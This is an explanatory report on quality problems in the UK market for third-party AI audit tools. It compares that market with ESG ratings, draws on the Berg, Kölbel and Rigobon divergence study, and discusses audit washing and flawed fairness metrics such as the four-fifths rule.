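# Quality assurance in the market for third-party AI audit tools

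## What AI audit tools are and why buyers cannot easily judge them

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the company running it, against stated criteria that ends in a reported finding. A bank might commission one to learn whether its credit model rejects women more often than men with similar finances, and a hospital might want one before it uses software to read scans. Audits are one part of AI assurance, the broader work of measuring and communicating whether people can trust an AI system. Assurance also includes advice, staff training and a company's own risk assessments. An audit tool is the software, test set or scoring method that an auditor uses to produce findings. An audit provider is the outside firm or body that carries out the audit or sells the tool for it.

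Sellers use terms such as "AI assurance" loosely. In interviews for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), a review by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together four UK regulators, providers complained that nobody has settled which services count as AI assurance. Researchers have used an even broader definition. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) counted as an audit tool any software, service, framework or other artifact that people use in audits, and found 390. Close to half help people set or manage standards (statements of principle, checklists, documentation templates), and only 8% of that group include any code or data. About three in ten measure how a system performs, and two tools help auditors present results to a wider audience. Most of the 390 are free and open source, partly because the researchers could collect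 only tools with a public listing, so the catalogue is a poor guide to what companies pay for.

### Three products under one name

A company shopping for an AI audit will meet testing software, governance platforms, and certificates or ratings. One firm may sell all of them.

Testing software runs a system on a set of test items and computes a measure from the outputs. Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 are free packages that compute measures of fairness. Suppose a hiring model shortlists 50 of every 100 men who apply and 30 of every 100 women. The software can compute the ratio of the two rates, 0.6, in seconds. A person still has to decide whether 0.6 is a failure, whether that ratio is the right measure, and whether the test applicants resemble the real ones.

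A governance platform collects evidence about how a company runs its AI, such as risk assessments, monitoring logs and records of who approved a model. Staff then check this evidence against a law or standard to see which clauses still lack a document. The review covers the company's procedures and can be completed without running the model, so a firm can have every document in place and still use a model that performs badly. DRCF found that smaller providers more often sell a hands-off governance review, while larger ones tend to offer a full technical audit with recommendations tailored to the client.

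A certificate or rating is a verdict meant to be shown to other people. In certification, an outside body states that a product, process, person or management system meets a standard, and what a buyer can learn from a certificate depends on which of these it covers. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. A company can hold a 42001 certificate even if the certifier never measured the error rate of any of its models.

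Accreditation is a formal check, usually by a national body, that a certifier or testing laboratory is competent and impartial. In Britain that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Firms without accreditation can still issue certificates, and customers may see little difference between these and those from accredited firms. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), UKAS was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. None of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

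### One audit, from developer to regulator

A developer might sell CV-ranking software to large employers, some of whom have started asking for proof that it is fair. The developer chooses an audit provider and pays its fee. The provider either uses free testing software or pays a tool vendor for a license. Some vendors also sell directly to developers, who then test their own systems.

To do a proper audit, the provider needs extensive information from its client. The UK government lists the boundaries of what the system is meant to do, its inputs (such as training data) and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, the arrangements for monitoring and updating it, and the governance documents. In practice, access ranges from the full inner workings to documents alone, and the developer mostly decides how much to give. Auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that companies often left out, or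 only partly disclosed, how they had sampled their data, where the data came from and which version of the model was in use. Access is harder to get when the client bought its AI from another company. Some providers second staff to the client's team or get clients to write audit access into their purchase contracts. Even a government tester depends on companies' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK's AI Security Institute, which evaluates the most advanced models before release, has no legal power to make companies share them.

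The provider gives its report to the developer. Many providers also sell fixes for the weaknesses they find, according to DRCF, so a client may pay the same firm to find problems and to fix them. If the developer wants a certificate, it can go to an accredited certifier, which pays UKAS for its accreditation. UKAS assessors check the certifier's competence, its procedures and a sample of its work, but they do not normally retest the CV-ranking software.

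The employer pays the developer for the software but pays the auditor nothing, and may see only the certificate or a summary. A regulator pays no one in the chain and sees only what the developer hands over, unless it opens an investigation with its own powers. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the British technology trade association, describes investors who require assurance evidence before they invest and insurers who consider it when deciding on cover. The job applicant whom the software ranks last has the most at stake but sees none of the audit evidence.

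Real chains can be longer. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) describes how British police, before rolling out live facial recognition, hired the National Physical Laboratory to test its accuracy and bias. The laboratory subcontracted a private company. The police, who used the technology, paid for the testing rather than leaving its maker to pay, which is healthier in one respect. But a citizen reassured by the laboratory's name is also relying on a company that neither the citizen nor, as far as the account goes, the police chose.

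### Why the buyer cannot tell a good audit from a bad one

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns how good they are. A shopper can judge a chair before paying for it and a restaurant meal after eating it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" in 1973 for a good whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is the standard example, because the owner can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part.

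AI audits fit the description well. Suppose the CV-ranking software passes. If nobody complains over the next year, the employer cannot tell whether the audit was thorough or the software happened to be sound. If a scandal breaks, the audit provider can say that the developer has since updated the model, that the employer used it for jobs the test did not cover, or that the fault lay outside the audit's agreed scope. Any of these may be true. The employer could pay for a second audit to check the first, but would have the same difficulty judging that one.

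When buyers cannot judge quality, cheap work can drive out good work. George Akerlof described this mechanism in 1970 using the market for used cars, and it also applies to audits. Suppose, for illustration, that a strict audit costs the provider £50,000 and a lenient one £10,000, and that clients who could tell them apart would pay up to £70,000 for the strict audit and £15,000 for the lenient one. A client who cannot tell them apart and thinks half of all providers are strict will pay at most the average, £42,500. This is less than a strict audit costs, so strict providers lose money on every job until they cut corners or leave. They can break even only if clients believe that at least 64% of providers are strict. As strict providers disappear, clients rightly expect less and offer less, until only lenient audits are sold, at £15,000 or below, even though both sides would gain from a strict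 audit at £60,000.

Akerlof's mechanism assumes that the client wants a strict audit, but many clients may not. Many providers told DRCF that reputation was the main reason their customers bought assurance, although foreign laws such as the EU AI Act were becoming more important. A developer that mostly wants a badge will choose a lenient audit even if it can tell it from a strict one, since a strict auditor charges more and may find something that delays the launch. The loss falls on those who later rely on the badge, so better-informed clients would solve only part of the problem.

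The fullest evidence on how well informed buyers are is in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that drew on a survey of 1,347 business leaders. Of these, 98% knew of risk assessments, 62% knew of bias audits, and 35% knew of red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its faults. Judging a bias audit also takes far more knowledge than having heard of one. In focus groups with 35 members of the public, participants deciding whether to trust a technology looked for a familiar brand, word of mouth, or a certificate or kitemark, all of which a lenient provider can have.

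Official documents openly describe the quality of the tools on sale as unclear, but they contain little evidence of tools that are actually bad. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Ojewale and colleagues describe that study, by Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon, as a survey of tools that governments use, so it is weak evidence about the products that private firms sell to one another. For now, the worry that cheap audits will drive out good ones is based more on economic theory and the history of older markets than on a record of failed AI audits.

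### How big the market is

DSIT counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance goods and services in the UK in 2024. Together they employed about 12,600 people and produced £1.01 billion of gross value added (the value of what they produce minus what they spend on bought-in goods and services). Many of these firms are not independent auditors. Only 84 specialise in AI assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion of the value added. The rest are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms with other lines of business, and 33 businesses that adopt AI and do assurance in-house. A 2023 government study found only 17 specialists. DSIT takes the increase as a sign of rapid growth, though some of it may be because the later search targeted such firms.

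The UK government roadmap of September 2025 repeats the figure of 524 firms and, a few paragraphs later, says the same 2024 analysis identified 161 "UK-based" assurance firms. DSIT's 2024 report does not contain the number 161, and no combination of its four categories adds up to it. Most likely, 524 counts every firm selling into the UK, wherever it is based, and 161 counts only those based in the UK, including the 84 specialists, though neither document confirms this.

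Two official forecasts of the market rest on different assumptions. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, the economic analysis done for DSIT, projected £6.53 billion by 2035 if the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even with many of today's barriers still in place. That is roughly 18 or 19% a year from the 2024 base. The roadmap's figure of £18.8 billion by the same date needs about 30% a year for eleven years. The government attaches one condition, that barriers to widespread AI adoption come down, and gives no method. Its wording is also inconsistent. The roadmap says "over" £18.8 billion, while the ministerial statement to Parliament on the day of publication, as reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 3rd September 2025* (2025), says "as much as". The larger number is best taken as an ambition. Both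 are in effect forecasts of sales, so a market made up largely of lenient audits could reach either.

Newer publications have not replaced the 2024 baseline, which Karner and colleagues used in January 2026 and techUK used in June. Official evidence on other countries only compares their markets with the UK's. DSIT found that the UK market was larger, relative to economic activity, than those of the United States, Germany and France. The Social Market Foundation (SMF), a British think tank, has published modelling with a much larger figure of $276 billion worldwide by 2030. That figure covers security, authentication and AI alignment (getting systems to do what people intend) as well as auditing, so it cannot be compared with the UK figures.

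### Four views of where it is heading

Many people who follow this market compare it with the older market for ESG ratings, which score a company's environmental, social and governance performance or risk. Rating firms sell these scores mainly to investors. Different firms often give the same company very different scores, and investors have no simple way to tell which is right.

One view is that AI audit tools are multiplying and giving conflicting verdicts on the same system. Another is that the choice of tool hardly matters, because an audit becomes a formality when the audited company pays for it. More optimistic observers expect buyers, insurers and private standards bodies to keep quality up, since each has something to lose from a bad audit. Others doubt that the market can do this alone and want auditors to be accredited and public inspectors to check their work.

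## The view that AI audits are going the way of ESG ratings

Some people expect AI audits to develop as ESG ratings have. The first ESG ratings appeared in the 1980s. Large financial data firms have since bought many of the early agencies, but agencies still disagree in their ratings. On this view, AI audit tools are at an earlier stage of the same process, and a developer's result may depend as much on the tool as on the system being audited.

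The main evidence on ESG ratings comes from *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022). The study used ratings from six agencies (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI) and the 709 indicators behind them to measure how much the agencies disagreed and trace the causes.

### How far ESG raters disagree

The economists took the 924 companies that all six agencies had rated in 2014, rescaled each agency's scores to the same average and spread, and calculated the correlation between each pair of agencies. A correlation of 1 means that two agencies' rescaled scores are identical, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with a mean of 0.54. At 0.54, one agency's scores account for only about 29% of the variation in another's.

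Agreement was weaker on the separate parts of the rating, with a mean correlation of 0.53 for environmental, 0.42 for social and 0.30 for governance. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among all six raters at once, was 0.55. Researchers who use it generally want at least 0.8 and treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

This disagreement between rating agencies makes it hard for an investor to tell a leader from an average company. Sustainalytics agrees most with the other agencies, yet some companies in its top tenth score below average with some of them.

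Credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to default, correlate at 0.99 across agencies. Berg and colleagues calculated that figure for illustration by converting letter grades from a 1998 study into numbers, so the second decimal place means little. The correlation is still far higher than for ESG ratings, and the researchers give two reasons for the gap. Default is a fairly well-defined event, whereas "ESG performance" depends on values that differ between people and change over time. Companies also report their finances under rules that have converged over a century, while much ESG reporting was voluntary and followed competing standards. Close agreement doesn't show that credit ratings are right, because raters can share the same mistake.

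The ESG figures also have limitations. KLD published only lists of strengths and weaknesses, so the economists calculated a total score for it by subtracting the number of weaknesses from the number of strengths. KLD and MSCI had the lowest correlations with the other raters, and some of KLD's disagreement may come from this scoring method. The data are also old, although repeating the analysis with 2017 ratings and without KLD gave very similar results.

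### Three sources of disagreement

Scope divergence arises when two raters consider different attributes, for example when one includes lobbying and the other ignores it. Measurement divergence arises when both cover the same attribute but use different indicators, for example when one judges labour practices by staff turnover and the other by the number of lawsuits from workers. Weight divergence arises when they give the same attributes different importance in the total rating.

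An invented company shows how the three combine. Rater A gives it 80 for emissions and 60 for labour, counts each for half, and arrives at a total of 70. Rater B gives it 40 for emissions, 60 for labour and 20 for lobbying, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and arrives at 40. To explain the 30-point gap, turn A's rating into B's one step at a time:

- Replace A's emissions score with B's. The total falls from 70 to 50, so measurement accounts for 20 points.
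- Give emissions twice the weight of labour, as B does. The total falls to 46.7, so weight accounts for 3.3 points.
- Add lobbying as a quarter of the total. The total falls to 40, so scope accounts for the remaining 6.7 points.

The split depends on the order of the steps. Suppose lobbying is added first, at a quarter of the total weight, and emissions and labour share the rest equally. The total drops to 57.5, so scope now accounts for 12.5 points. Switching to B's weights then raises the total to 60, because A's emissions score is still high and now counts for more. This widens the gap, so weight's contribution is negative.

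| Order of the steps | Measurement | Scope | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement, weight, scope | 20 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Scope, weight, measurement | 20 | 12.5 | −2.5 |
| Weight, measurement, scope | 26.7 | 6.7 | −3.3 |

Measurement is the largest source in all three rows, but its exact share depends partly on how it is calculated. The same caution applies to the real figures.

### What the six raters disagreed about

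The agencies organise their indicators in incompatible ways. Refinitiv had 282 and Moody's ESG had 38. Berg and colleagues therefore sorted all 709 into a common taxonomy of 64 categories, creating a category whenever at least two agencies had an indicator for the same attribute. All eleven water indicators, for instance, went into one category, whether they measured use, recycling or the quality of a company's policy. All six agencies had indicators in only ten categories, including energy, product safety and supply chains, while three had indicators for taxes. No other agency had a match for 94 of the indicators.

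Next, the economists averaged each agency's indicators within each category to get category scores, then used regression to estimate the weight each agency gave to each category. Simple weighted sums reproduced the agencies' totals well, accounting for 79% (MSCI) to 99% (KLD) of the variation. The KLD figure is unsurprising because the economists had calculated that total themselves by adding and subtracting.

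They could then split the gap between any two raters without a sequence of steps. Scope is the part of the gap that comes from categories only one of the two covers. For the categories both cover, they estimated a single set of weights that fitted both raters as well as possible. Any gap that remains when both raters use these weights must come from measurement. Weight is the rest of the original gap. The reported percentages are shares of the variance of these gaps across companies, and a share can be negative when one source tends to offset another.

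Averaged over the 15 pairs of raters, measurement contributed 56% of the divergence, scope 38% and weight 6%. MSCI pulls these averages a long way. Besides scoring how well a company manages an issue, MSCI scores how much the issue matters to that company, and no other agency had a counterpart to those scores. Splitting the published results for the 15 pairs into those with and without MSCI gives this:

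| | Measurement | Scope | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 pairs | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 10 pairs without MSCI | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 5 pairs with MSCI | 36% | 68% | −4% |

Whether measurement matters more than scope also depends on the method. With an existing taxonomy of 26 broader categories, measurement's share rose to 60%. With a regression-based way of splitting the gap, scope mattered as much as measurement. Weight played a small role in every version, even though the agencies set very different priorities. KLD's three most important categories were climate risk, product safety and pay, while those of Moody's ESG were diversity, environmental policy and labour practices.

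Some of the measurement divergence concerned plain facts. Membership of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for companies, is a matter of public record, yet two agencies' scores for it correlated at 0.92 instead of 1. The correlation was 0.59 for whether the chief executive also chairs the board. Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG were negatively correlated on lobbying, so companies that scored well with one tended to score badly with the other.

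ESG raters also disagreed more about individual categories than about broader scores. Their scores for water and energy had average correlations of 0.36 and 0.38, compared with 0.53 for the environmental part as a whole. Presumably some errors cancel out when a rater adds up many categories. An audit that tests a single property cannot benefit from this, so the correlations between whole ESG ratings may overstate how closely such audits would agree.

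### The rater effect

Berg and colleagues found that some of the measurement error in ESG ratings follows a pattern, so investors can't assume that averaging several ratings will remove most of the noise. An agency that gives a company a good score in one category tends to give it good scores in the others. They call this the rater effect, known in psychology as the halo effect.

To measure it, they pooled the scores for the categories that all the raters covered. The company a score belonged to explained 22% of the variation. Allowing each agency to have its own overall opinion of each company raised this to 38%. When they first accounted for companies being good in some categories and bad in others, the same step raised the figure from 47% to 62%. Either way, an agency's general opinion of a company explains 15 or 16 percentage points of the variation in scores meant to measure specific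 things.

The cause is uncertain. Agencies may assign analysts to companies rather than to categories, so one person's impression of a company affects all its scores. The economists also learned from S&P Global that some raters send companies a questionnaire and give no credit for an indicator if the company leaves the question blank, however well it performs. A company that fills in forms diligently will then look good in every category. Commercial incentives could also contribute, but the study did not test for them.

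### The same sources in AI audits

All three sources have close counterparts in AI audits. In the CV-ranking example, one auditor tests the software for bias against women, while another also tests for bias by age and checks whether applicants can fool it with hidden keywords, so their reports differ in scope. If both auditors combine their results into a single score, they may also weight those results differently.

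Competent auditors can contradict each other most sharply over measurement, even when they use the same data and make no arithmetical mistakes. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 36 of the women are qualified. The software shortlists 45 qualified men and 27 qualified women, plus five unqualified men and three unqualified women. An auditor who compares all applicants finds shortlisting rates of 50% for men and 30% for women, a ratio of 0.6, and reports serious bias. Another auditor, comparing only qualified applicants, finds a rate of 75% for both sexes and reports none.

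Whether that counts as a disagreement about measurement is debatable. The two auditors arguably tested different attributes, equal outcomes and equal treatment of the qualified, which would make it a difference of scope. The ESG study faced the same problem. If the economists had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap between the raters and attributed all the divergence to scope. Broader categories cause more of the disagreement to be classified as measurement, so the 56% figure can't serve as a forecast for AI audits. The lesson for AI audits is that agreeing on a list of topics ("test for gender bias") still leaves most of the room for disagreement.

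Governance reviews probably have a similar rater effect. An auditor impressed by tidy documents may be generous on points that call for judgment, and a missing document may count as a failure even if the company does the work it would describe. This is a guess by analogy, but corporate governance and environmental management systems were among the five ESG categories where measurement divergence mattered most to the final ratings. Both largely concern how a company organises and controls itself, which governance reviews also examine.

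### Where the comparison holds

AI audits most resemble ESG ratings in that there is no single outcome to check them against. When a company with a safe credit rating defaults, the default is evidence against the rating. No comparable event tests the claim that a company is "sustainable" or that an AI system is "fair" or "well governed". Audits of narrower claims, such as accuracy or security, are closer to credit ratings because their findings can be tested. A hospital can compare the results of scan-reading software with later biopsies, and a security tester can show that an attack works.

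Both markets have also attracted many providers, with hundreds of firms selling AI assurance in Britain alone. Many people expect the confusion to clear once a few large firms take over, though the history of ESG ratings gives little reason to expect this. MSCI came to own KLD in 2010, Moody's bought Vigeo-Eiris in 2019 and S&P Global bought RobecoSAM the same year, but the ratings that disagreed in the study already came from the market's leading firms. Even the KLD and MSCI ratings, which had the same owner and probably used very similar data, differed, mostly because they covered different things.

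A third similarity, though only a partial one, is the use of proprietary methods. Most ESG raters do not share their raw data, so the economists could only approximately match indicators from different agencies. They also had to estimate the weights each agency gave its indicators. Commercial AI audit tools can be just as closed. But many of the tools that researchers have catalogued are free and open source, so anyone can read the code that computes a fairness ratio. Outsiders still usually cannot see how an auditor chose the ratio and the test data for a particular client.

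### Where the comparison fails

Auditors can run the same test on an AI system many times under controlled conditions, whereas ESG agencies that disagree about a company's labour practices in 2014 can only argue over the records. Two AI auditors who disagree can swap test items and code, then change one thing at a time to find exactly where their results diverge, much as in the example with raters A and B. Researchers can also run several tools on one system and measure how well they agree.

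This is the best reason to think that AI audits could avoid the problems of ESG ratings, because it concerns measurement, the largest source of divergence. But it applies only to audits that run the system. Governance reviews and management system certificates depend on documents and interviews, as ESG ratings do. Retesting also requires access to the same version of the model, which the developer controls and may have updated since. And rerunning the tests can't settle whether 0.6 or 1.0 was the right figure for the CV-ranking software, because that disagreement is about what fairness means.

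Many AI audits end in a pass or a fail, while ESG raters give a score or grade. A cut-off can make disagreement look larger or smaller than it is. If the pass mark for the shortlisting ratio is 0.8, two tools that measure 0.79 and 0.81 return opposite verdicts despite nearly agreeing, while two that measure 0.81 and 0.99 both return a pass despite a large difference. Counting conflicting verdicts would therefore be a bad way to compare AI audits with ESG ratings.

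The most worrying difference is that in most AI audits, the audited company pays for the audit and picks the auditor. Investors buy most ESG ratings, and the agencies rate companies whether or not the companies want it. Berg and colleagues conclude that ratings shopping, in which a company seeks the most favorable agency, does not apply to ESG raters, although some raters have other commercial ties to the companies they rate.

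When six agencies publish different ESG scores for one company, investors are confused, but they can see the disagreement. An AI developer can hide disagreement between audit tools by trying several in private and publishing only the result it likes. Suppose a system is bad enough that each of four tools has only a 30% chance of passing it, and that the tools err independently. A developer that tries all four has a 76% chance of getting at least one pass, and the public sees only that pass. If every developer did this, the published audits would agree almost perfectly, because nearly all of them would be passes. Economists were able to study ESG disagreement because all six agencies had rated the same 924 companies. Published AI audits may never provide data like that, so audit tools could be as unreliable as ESG ratings without the public being able to tell.

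### What regulators did about ESG ratings

The European Union acted first, with a regulation adopted in 2024 that has applied since 2 July 2026. *ESG Rating Providers*, a guide from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the raters, sets out the timetable. Existing agencies had until 2 August to notify ESMA that they meant to continue, and medium-sized and large ones had until 2 November to apply for authorisation. Those that gave notice may keep operating until ESMA approves or rejects them. Small raters get a lighter regime for three years. To qualify, a firm may exceed at most one of three limits: a balance sheet of €5 million, turnover of €10 million and 50 employees.

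A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes two sets of detailed rules that the EU published on 28 July, after the start date. One specifies what raters must disclose to the public, users of ratings and the companies they rate. The other specifies how raters must separate rating work from their other activities. According to the law firm Linklaters, the rules apply retroactively from 2 July.

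The UK is about two years behind. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, published its final rules on 3 November 2026. Raters can apply for authorisation from 24 June 2027 and will need it from 29 June 2028, according to the FCA's announcement, *PS26/22*. The FCA set out raters' fees on 25 November, as BusinessGreen's *FCA sets out regulatory fees for ESG ratings providers* (2026) reported. The British regime will start 45 years after the earliest ESG rating agency was founded.

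The UK rules govern how firms produce, manage and communicate ESG ratings but do not prescribe a methodology or view of sustainability, according to Wraight (2026) in *FCA finalises rules to make ESG rating providers seek authorisation*. The EU seems to have made the same choice. *ESG Ratings*, from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, lists methodology, organisation and disclosure among the subjects on which the EU regulation sets requirements. But the two sets of detailed rules from July cover publishing information and separating businesses, neither of which requires a common formula.

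The regimes differ more on conflicts of interest. The EU has specific rules on separating business lines. The FCA's *ESG (Environmental, Social, Governance) ratings* (2025), the consultation paper that preceded the final rules, proposes broader principles. Raters would have to identify, prevent, manage and disclose conflicts, but would have more freedom in how they do it. The FCA reserved its more detailed rules for transparency, which it considered an area of greater harm. In its survey, fewer users of ratings had concerns about conflicts of interest (26%) than about transparency (48%) or systems and controls, such as outdated or inaccurate data (55%). Concern about conflicts could well be more common with AI audits, since the company under audit usually pays.

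Neither regime directly aims to make raters agree. In its consultation paper, the FCA says it wants users to understand better why ratings vary between providers, and it still expects them to check whether a rating suits their purpose. Its proposals would also give rated companies a chance to correct factual errors, which might remove disagreements over basic facts, such as who chairs the board. It is too early to know whether any of this works, because the EU rules have applied for five months and the British ones have not started.

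### Why the study's authors oppose a standard rating

*The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023), an essay by Jason Jay of MIT and the three economists who documented the disagreement, argues that regulators should not order every agency to use the same formula, because a standard would fix an imperfect measure in place. Companies would learn to manipulate it, and raters would have no reason to look for a better one. If a regulator judged fair treatment by the proportion of women in management, for instance, a company could reach the right proportion and go on treating women badly.

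They also argue that nobody can choose the right weights for everyone. Suppose one person ranks climate above discrimination and discrimination above poverty. A second ranks discrimination first, then poverty, then climate, and a third ranks poverty first, then climate, then discrimination. In two-way votes, climate beats discrimination, discrimination beats poverty, and poverty beats climate, each by two votes to one. The group therefore has no consistent ranking for a standard to adopt, even though each person's ranking is consistent. This old result in voting theory, the Condorcet paradox, is a sound objection to official weights. But weights account for only 6% of the divergence in their own study, so the paradox does little to show that regulators should leave measurement alone.

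On measurement, they would standardise what companies report and leave raters to interpret it. If every company counted its carbon emissions in the same way, raters would agree on the figures but could still disagree about how much the emissions matter. They would also make raters disclose their methods and sort their scores into common categories, so that an investor could swap one agency's water score for another's. The FCA's summary of its proposals includes the disclosure of methods but not common categories.

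This programme warrants some caution. Other researchers have found that more disclosure by companies can go with more disagreement among raters. Asset managers that use ratings also help fund the authors' work, and they would gain from more open competition among raters. Still, the authors do not defend the ratings as they stand, and estimate that noise makes up more than 60% of a typical score. They think the remainder is worth keeping because the relationship between ESG scores and share returns becomes much stronger once they correct for the noise. Some disagreement may also be useful if raters specialise in different things.

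The case against a single standard applies only partly to AI audits. A developer that knows the test items can tune its system to pass them without making it any fairer, and tuning software is usually easier than changing how a large company behaves. That is a good reason to keep test items secret and change them often. But a law that requires hiring tools to be fair can't be applied without deciding whether a ratio of 0.6 is acceptable. An investor can weigh six ESG opinions, whereas a rejected job applicant has to accept whichever definition of fairness the developer's auditor used. In such cases, legislators may have to set the definition and the pass mark themselves, and let auditors compete on how well they test against them.

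The proposal to standardise disclosure applies more easily to AI audits. Auditors have complained that clients leave out how they sampled their data or which version of the model is in use. Two auditors who test different versions may disagree even if they use the same methods. Requiring every client to supply a standard list of facts would prevent this without telling auditors how to test.

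## The view that paid audits turn into paperwork

A standard list of facts helps an auditor only if someone compares the list with the system it describes. Sceptics doubt that anyone will, because they think a company that chooses and pays its auditor will mostly buy documents. They expect that asking the company for more documents will produce them without leading anyone to check the system.

### From checking the work to checking the records

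The argument is older than AI auditing. In *The Audit Society* (Power 1999, first published in 1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, tried to explain why Britain had begun to audit hospitals, universities and local councils as well as company accounts. He thought people had come to expect more from audits than auditors could deliver.

Tracing every payment in a large company would cost too much, so auditors turned first to samples and then to the company's own controls, such as a rule that two people must approve each payment. If the controls look sound, the auditor trusts the accounts. Relying on controls is even more tempting where the work itself is hard to judge. An outsider will struggle to say whether a hospital ward treats its patients well, but can easily check that the ward has a procedure for reviewing treatment and keeps minutes of the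 reviews. Organisations that expect an audit therefore write procedures and keep minutes, and auditors end up examining these internal checks without anyone from outside examining the quality of the work.

An auditor of the CV-ranking software could do any of the following:

- run the software on a set of applicants and compare the shortlisting rates;
- confirm that the developer has run such a test;
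- confirm that the developer has a policy requiring such tests;
- confirm that a committee reviews the policy every year.

Each item on the list costs less than the one above it and needs less tailoring to the client. A developer whose software shortlists women at 0.6 times the rate of men could pass the last three without lying.

Power described two ways organisations respond to audits. Some give the job of satisfying auditors to a separate office, and everyone else carries on as before. In others, staff shift their effort to whatever the auditor counts. This changes behaviour, though not always for the better.

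Power describes how this happens and gives examples, but did not measure how often it happens. Checking controls can also be the better choice. A test of the CV-ranking software covers one version and one set of applicants, while a routine that makes the developer test every update also covers future versions. Checking controls does harm when nobody finds out whether the routine works.

### Audit washing

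In 2022 Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu raised a similar suspicion about AI audits in a paper for the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute. They warned of "audit washing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company uses an audit to make a bad practice look respectable. A poor audit can be worse than none, because it gives customers and regulators a reason to stop scrutinising the company. Goodman and Trehu argued that any law requiring an audit should specify who carries it out, what they examine, why, and against which standards.

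An audit can be mere paperwork even if every number in it is correct. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of software that claims to predict "criminality" or "trustworthiness". An auditor can measure its accuracy without asking whether anyone should sell it, and the developer can then advertise the audit. One auditor also told the researchers that organisations often ask what liability they take on by doing audit work themselves, and that this is a main reason they contract it out.

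Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argued in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that current approaches can do harm. They think companies' self-audits easily become "safety-washing" and that industry-led audits and standards lack credibility. But they object more to the present arrangements than to auditing itself, and they consider external audits an improvement on internal ones, provided credible standards exist.

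### What the tools help auditors do

If AI audits regularly led to repairs, one might expect to find plenty of tools for discovering harms and for making sure that somebody fixes them. Ojewale and colleagues sorted their 390 tools by the stage of an audit that each one supports:

| What the tools help with | Number |
|---|---|
| Setting and managing standards | 184 |
| Measuring and explaining performance | 116 |
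| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data from outside the company | 42 |
| Campaigning for changes after an audit | 13 |
| Getting controlled access to a company's data or models | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

The numbers add up to 412, so some tools must appear in more than one row. The researchers found no public register of audit reports, so an auditor has no obvious place to publish findings or look up anyone else's.

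The table supports the sceptics only indirectly. A developer can fix a fault without special software, and a shortage of campaigning tools is weak evidence of how often clients act on what they learn. The interviews provide more direct evidence. One auditor described an audited organisation blocking publication of the results, and another described one unduly restricting the audit's scope. A third said the people who get access are usually those "willing to say nice things" about the technology. The 27 interviews, with 35 people at 24 organisations, came largely through the researchers' professional contacts. They establish that such interference happens, but not how common it is.

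An earlier survey gives a rough idea of how seldom audited companies promise to fix the problems found. Sasha Costanza-Chock and two colleagues surveyed 152 audit practitioners in 2022. More than 65% said their work lacked accountability, which the survey defined as a commitment by the audited company to address the problems within a set time. Only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

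### Faulty methods in official tools

Sceptics also doubt the measurements in the paperwork. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a study for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, examined more than 30 tools and related documents, mostly from governments and international bodies. Eighteen fully met its definition of an AI governance tool. Seven of those 18, or 38.9%, featured at least one method that other researchers had shown to be unsuitable or out of context. The UK government cites this finding as 38%.

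Two of the three methods counted as faulty, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input, such as an applicant's years of experience, contributed to a model's decision. Both approximate a complicated model with a simpler one, which can produce misleading explanations. LIME also relies on random sampling, so a second run can explain the same decision differently.

The third is the four-fifths rule, from American guidelines on hiring issued in 1978. Federal agencies compare each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group, and generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines allow for exceptions in both directions, but a programmer who turns the rule into a pass mark leaves these out. Suppose a tool passes any system that scores at least 0.8, and three employers use it:

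- A small firm has ten male and ten female applicants, and its software shortlists five men and three women. The ratio is 0.6, a fail, although chance could easily produce a gap of two people.
- A large firm has 10,000 of each, and its software shortlists 5,000 men and 4,100 women. The ratio is 0.82, a pass, although chance could not plausibly account for a gap of 900.
- A third firm has 100 applicants from each of four groups. Its software shortlists 50 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 32 Black women. The ratio is 0.82 for women against men and 0.82 for Black applicants against white ones, so the software passes on both sex and race. Yet Black women succeed at only 0.64 times the rate of any other group.

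Researchers call the last problem fairness gerrymandering. Some tools also apply the rule to loans, or to hiring outside the United States, which is another problem because nobody chose the 0.8 threshold for those decisions.

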